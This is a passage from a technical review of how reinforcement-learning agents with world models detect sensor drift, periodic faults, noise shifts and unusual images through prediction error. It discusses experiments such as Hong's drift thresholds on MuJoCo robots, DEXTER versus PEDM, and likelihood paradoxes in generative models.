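What an agent learns depends partly on which of its parts can change. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) criticises an earlier method for updating the network through which a policy perceives the world, because this treats a change in physics as a change in perception. JEPA-TTT has the opposite weakness. Its encoder stays fixed, so the predictor would have to treat a camera fault as a change in physics. Zhang and colleagues say JEPA-TTT isn't designed for visual changes.

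Adapting to a degraded view is sometimes the right response. AdaJEPA updates the last layers of both the encoder and the predictor after each planning step, which improved success on the block-pushing task Push-T under blur, pixel noise and darkness. If a lens is permanently scratched, learning to read the scratched images is sensible as long as the traffic light is still visible in them, but training on those images can't recover a light that the scratch hides.

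It would be sensible to check a suspect sensor against an independent one before retraining, for example by comparing the speed sensor's readings with satellite positioning. The agent could also keep a frozen copy of its original world model. The copy's error would stay high after retraining, so an engineer could still see that something had changed.

### Learning while the robot is still moving

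Even when retraining is the right response, the robot has to make mistakes to learn. The model car crashed during its first minutes on the track. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent usually has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it. They suggest adding a supervisory controller that blocks dangerous actions.

A latent safety filter might do this job, but it would need updating too. Its value function was learned from the old world model, so it may let through actions that are no longer safe. If retraining also changes the encoder, the filter's inputs will no longer represent what they did when it was trained. Surprise thresholds need to be recalibrated for the same reason.

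How much risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives. Domberg and Schildbach contrast an inspection robot in a factory, which may only need to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, with a rover on another planet, which has to keep trying. A car with weak brakes is more like the inspection robot, because it can pull over and engineers can retrain its model from stops recorded on a closed track before it returns to traffic.

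## Disturbances that surprise does not catch

Most of these methods use surprise to decide when a car should retrain for weaker brakes, reject a bad frame or hand control to a safety filter, but surprise is an imperfect trigger. Prediction error hardly separates plans that work from plans that fail, a sensor that shows nothing useful causes no surprise, and the members of an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. Surprise can also stay low while a real fault gets steadily worse.

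### Slow drift

Suppose a car's speed sensor drifts a further 0.01 km/h below the true speed at every step. At 20 steps a second, it reads 12 km/h too low after a minute. A model that predicts the next reading from the last one makes almost no error, because the last reading was wrong by nearly the same amount. At a true speed of 50 km/h, the sensor now reads 38.00, the model predicts 38.00 for the next step, and the next reading is 37.99. The prediction error grows only if the false speed makes other predictions wrong, such as how far the car will move between two camera frames.

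Hong measured how fast drift must be for prediction error to reveal it, using four robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding a steadily growing offset to the velocity readings, so a drift rate of 0.001 per step produced an offset of 0.7 by step 1,000. Three families of detectors monitored the squared error of the model's next-state predictions. The first flagged errors far above their normal average, the second flagged unusually variable errors, and the third flagged errors above a high percentile of the normal ones. Each condition had 80 episodes.

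In all three families, detectors hardly ever responded below a threshold drift rate and nearly always responded at somewhat higher rates. The table gives the range of this threshold across settings of the first family.

| Robot | Average error without drift | Detection threshold (drift per step) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
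| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |

A more accurate model did not detect slower drift. Hopper's model had the smallest errors but the highest threshold for detecting drift. Enlarging HalfCheetah's model from 128 to 1,024 hidden units cut its error from 0.254 to 0.145 but barely changed the threshold. The first family of detectors divides each error by its normal spread, and the larger model reduced both the error and the spread.

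The threshold probably also depends on how long the drift lasts. A drift of 0.0001 per step reaches an offset of 0.21 in 2,100 steps, the same offset that 0.0003 per step reaches in Hong's 700. A detector that compares errors with a fixed normal level, as Hong's first family did, might therefore catch the slower drift eventually. But one that keeps updating its normal level might never catch it, because the level can rise with the error. The rolling average in Domberg and Schildbach's retraining trigger could have this weakness.

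Hong's model was a simple network that predicted the next state from the current state and action. It had no memory or latent state and did not use camera images. Hong says it is unknown whether the results carry over to recurrent state-space models like DreamerV3's. Memory could help a model detect drift by letting it compare the latest readings with much older ones, but the model could also learn to treat the drift as normal.

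Drift in the world's physics can be just as hard to catch in time. In one LunarLander test by Mittag and colleagues, the spacecraft's movements grew gradually over 200 steps, becoming larger than its engines should have produced. The ensemble detector PEDM ranked the disturbed steps well, with an AUROC of 0.869, but raised its alarm after 326 steps on average, when only 334 remained in the episode. The detector that uses simple statistics of recent steps had a lower AUROC (0.799) but raised its alarm after 81 steps.

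### Robots that fall before the alarm

Hopper, which balances on one leg, often fell before any detector had the roughly 50 steps of drifted readings it needed to detect the drift. At a drift rate of 0.05, Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector raised an alarm. Hong calls this "collapse before awareness" and found it with every type of detector and every size of model. Walker2d showed a milder form, and the two more stable robots did not show it.

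Drift did not cause every Hopper fall, since about half of the episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift. With stronger drift the share rose above 99%, which suggests that drift made falls much more likely. The missing alarms are also hard to reconcile with Hong's claim that detection rises to nearly 100% as drift gets faster. A rate of 0.05 is more than four times Hopper's highest threshold in the table, yet nothing detected it. For a fragile robot, faster drift can apparently be harder to detect than slower drift, because the robot falls sooner.

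Making the detector more sensitive would shorten the delay but add false alarms. The detectors for Walker2d already raised alarms in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. CUSUM, which adds up small errors over time, had a false positive rate above 95% in Hong's tests because the model's normal error did not stay at one level.

### Is periodic drift undetectable?

Hong also replaced the growing offset with a sine wave that repeated every 100 steps. No detector flagged it on any of the robots, even at the largest amplitude of 0.5. Hong explains that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no information about the drift and even a more sensitive detector would miss it.

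The experiments don't support such a strong claim, partly because Hong did not match the two kinds of drift in size. Linear drift at a rate of 0.001 reaches an offset of 0.7, while the strongest wave never exceeds 0.5. The mismatch is far larger in the study's spectral analysis, which compared both at a setting of 0.01. Linear drift raised the power of the error signal to about 202 times its normal level, while the power under the wave was 0.8 times normal. But at that setting the linear offset reaches 7 and the wave peaks at 0.01, so the linear disturbance was 700 times as large.

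Squared errors also do not cancel. An offset of +0.5 and an offset of −0.5 both contribute 0.25. If $n$ is the model's usual error, with an average of zero, and $o$ is an unrelated error that the wave adds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(n+o)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[n^2] + \mathbb{E}[o^2],$$

and the last term is positive for any wave that affects the predictions.

More likely, a one-step model responds mostly to changes in the offset, as in the speed sensor example. Hong's strongest wave changes by at most about 0.03 per step. The average square of that change is about 0.0005, far too small to stand out against HalfCheetah's normal error of 0.163. A wave ten times as fast would make that average about 100 times as large, but Hong tested only one frequency.

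This can't be the whole explanation, because slow linear drift changes even less per step, and the most sensitive settings still detected it on HalfCheetah. They did so at a drift rate of 0.0003, when the offset never exceeded 0.21, less than half the peak of the strongest wave. Perhaps an offset that lasts hundreds of steps pushes the robot into unfamiliar movements, while a wave that reverses every 50 steps does not.

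The counts are also puzzling. If Walker2d's detectors raise alarms in at least 12% of episodes without meaningful drift, they should raise accidental alarms in a similar share of episodes with a sine wave, but Hong reports rates indistinguishable from zero. The safest reading is that these detectors missed one slow wave, which is still a serious weakness when a sensor's error follows a cycle such as engine vibration or daily temperature.

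### Noise that the model has learned to expect

Training on noisy data makes an agent more robust but can also cause surprise detection to miss faults it would otherwise catch. Suppose a model trained only in clear weather predicts a car's distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A sensor fault that shifts the reading by 30 cm then gives a normalised error of 3.0. After training in heavy rain, the model may predict a standard deviation of 30 cm in the same conditions, and the same fault gives only 1.0. Detectors that use raw prediction error have a similar problem, because the error may not shrink but a threshold calibrated on rainy drives will be higher.

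*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* tested a difficult case by training agents in simulations with random noise, then changing the noise partway through an episode without making it larger. The noise values were independent of each other before the change, but afterwards each was close to the previous one or to the one two steps earlier. Dust on a lens has a comparable effect, because it distorts successive frames in the same way.

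PEDM had learned to predict noise of that size, so it hardly responded. In the simplest test, where the observation consisted only of noise, its AUROC was 0.51 for the one-step pattern and 0.50 for the two-step pattern. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, scored 0.89 and 0.83. DEXTER summarises the last ten observations with a large set of statistics, including how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and checks whether the summary is unusual. With a CUSUM rule added, it raised an alarm after about 20 steps for the one-step pattern, while PEDM took 200, the longest delay the test could record.

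The change was therefore detectable, but prediction error was the wrong signal to use. DEXTER's statistics also include the frequencies present in a signal, so DEXTER might detect a periodic fault like Hong's, although the paper did not test one. But it cannot replace prediction error. When a severe fault added an offset to the actions in Cartpole, PEDM had an AUROC of 1.0 and DEXTER had 0.71. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

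Familiar noise can also be harmful. The researchers set their "strong" noise at the level that cut an agent's reward by about half even after it had trained with that noise. A detector calibrated on that agent's experience treats the noise as normal, so low surprise shows that the agent has seen such conditions before but not that it can handle them.

Surprise is also a weak defence against attackers. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) reported that deliberate manipulation that stays consistent over time can raise surprise only slightly.

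### Simple images that look normal

Mud on a lens and thick fog both produce dull, uniform pictures. Research on generative models suggests that a model trained on busy streets may not assign such pictures a low probability, even though they look very different from its training images.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the probability density Glow assigned to new images in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and photographs of house numbers, which Glow had never seen, averaged 2.389. Images of a single colour scored lowest, at 0.589.

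Two other types of model also assigned higher probability to the house numbers, including the variational autoencoder, a close relative of DreamerV3's world model. Averaging five Glow models did not help. A Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the effect to variance. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them, so they "sit inside" the region that the model covers.

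Later work offered other explanations. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argued that the most probable outcomes need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur. They therefore flagged inputs whose probability was far from the usual level, whether too low or too high. This caught several of the difficult cases, but other researchers have disputed the explanation. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that probability falls as images become more complex and proposed a score that corrects for complexity.

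*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains why the models never generate the simple images to which they assign such high densities. The probability of a region depends on both its density and its volume. A density of 1,000 over a width of one millionth contains a probability of only 0.001, while a density of 1 over a width of 0.9 contains 0.9. Simple images can vary in fewer independent directions, so they occupy a very thin region, which can have a high density but almost no total probability.

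Their method therefore accepts an image as normal only if its density is high and it can vary in enough directions. They estimate the number of directions from the trained model. The table shows AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Unfamiliar images | Flow model: density alone | Flow model: both checks | Diffusion model: density alone | Diffusion model: both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
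| Faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |

With density alone, the models almost always ranked the house numbers as more normal than new CIFAR-10 photographs. The second check nearly reversed this ranking, but it helped much less with faces. The method currently works only for these two types of model, so a DreamerV3-style agent could not use it directly.

The preference for simple images extends beyond a few models and datasets. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found it in flow, diffusion and autoregressive models, and in probability estimates derived from encoders not designed to provide them. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed it for rectified flow models. When Lu and colleagues trained Glow on a single complex photograph, it ranked thousands of unseen images in much the same order as a Glow trained on the full collection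 (correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training).

They also found strong evidence against the variance explanation. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the house numbers made them less probable than the CIFAR-10 photographs, even though their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Lu and colleagues say that the cause remains an open problem.

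These studies measured probability rather than Bayesian surprise, and none tested a world model while it controlled an agent. Of the surprise scores, reconstruction error seems the most likely to share the problem, because a uniform image is easy to reconstruct. In the earlier example of WISER's check, normal frames had an average error of 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the agent rejected frames above 0.040. A muddy grey frame reconstructed with an error of 0.005 would pass, but a second limit three standard deviations below the average, at 0.008, would reject it. WISER coped with glare in CARLA, so bright, washed-out frames do not always pass, but it would be sensible to test a detector on blank and foggy images before relying on it.

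### Signals that could catch these failures

Some faults affect the task without affecting what the agent observes. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) made the reward drift but left the observations and actions alone. The scores of their detectors, which use only observations and actions, did not change. A CUSUM detector that monitored the reward had an AUROC of 0.51 for the mildest drift and 0.96 for the most severe. This was an easy test, since the detector monitored the only thing that had changed, but it shows why an agent needs a check on the task itself. Domberg and Schildbach recommend monitoring reward and observations together, because reward can be sparse or late and observation error does not reveal the effect on the task. For a car without a reward signal, stopping distances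 or lane departures could serve the same purpose.

Comparing a sensor with an independent one should reveal drift, because the gap between their readings is visible however slowly it developed. The best experimental evidence for this is indirect. In the LunarLander benchmark, one disturbance shuffled some of the spacecraft's readings over time, so that each reading stayed within its usual range but no longer matched the others. The detector based on recent statistics caught it immediately, with an AUROC of 0.999. But shuffling also destroys the order of each reading's values, so the detector may have responded to sudden jumps instead of the mismatch between readings.

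Detectors could also catch some weak disturbances by making better use of prediction error. The detector that Mittag and colleagues introduced in November 2026 averages its score over 20 steps and compares each step with the normal score for that point in an episode. Across six environments, its AUROC for the weakest disturbances was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for PEDM. At medium strength, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. The researchers expected the benefit to come from comparing predictions forward and backward in time, but a version that only predicted forward did about as well. Earlier detectors therefore seem to be weak partly because of how they process prediction errors. Comparing scores at the same point in an episode suits robots that repeat one task, but it is less suited to driving because car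 journeys don't follow a fixed timetable.

Delayed observations remain difficult to detect even with these improvements. The best AUROC for delay on LunarLander was about 0.70 in the first benchmark and 0.68 with the new detector. Timestamps would probably work better than any of these detectors. If the camera stamps each frame with its capture time, the agent can measure the delay directly, provided the fault does not affect the timestamps.

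An agent can also schedule its checks instead of waiting for an alarm. *Certified World Models as Sensing Clocks* (2026) points out that reactive monitors respond only after the error has grown. It proposes that an agent acting on predictions should calculate how long they will remain valid and take a new observation before that time runs out. This could supply the time limit that WISER's predictive mode lacks. It would not help with Hopper, where the new observations themselves drift.

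Hong recommends an external monitor for robots like Hopper but did not test one. Such a monitor would have to respond within about 25 steps, so it could not collect 50 steps of prediction errors first. A separate tilt sensor that triggers a recovery movement as soon as the robot starts to lean might be fast enough, if the robot can still recover by then.
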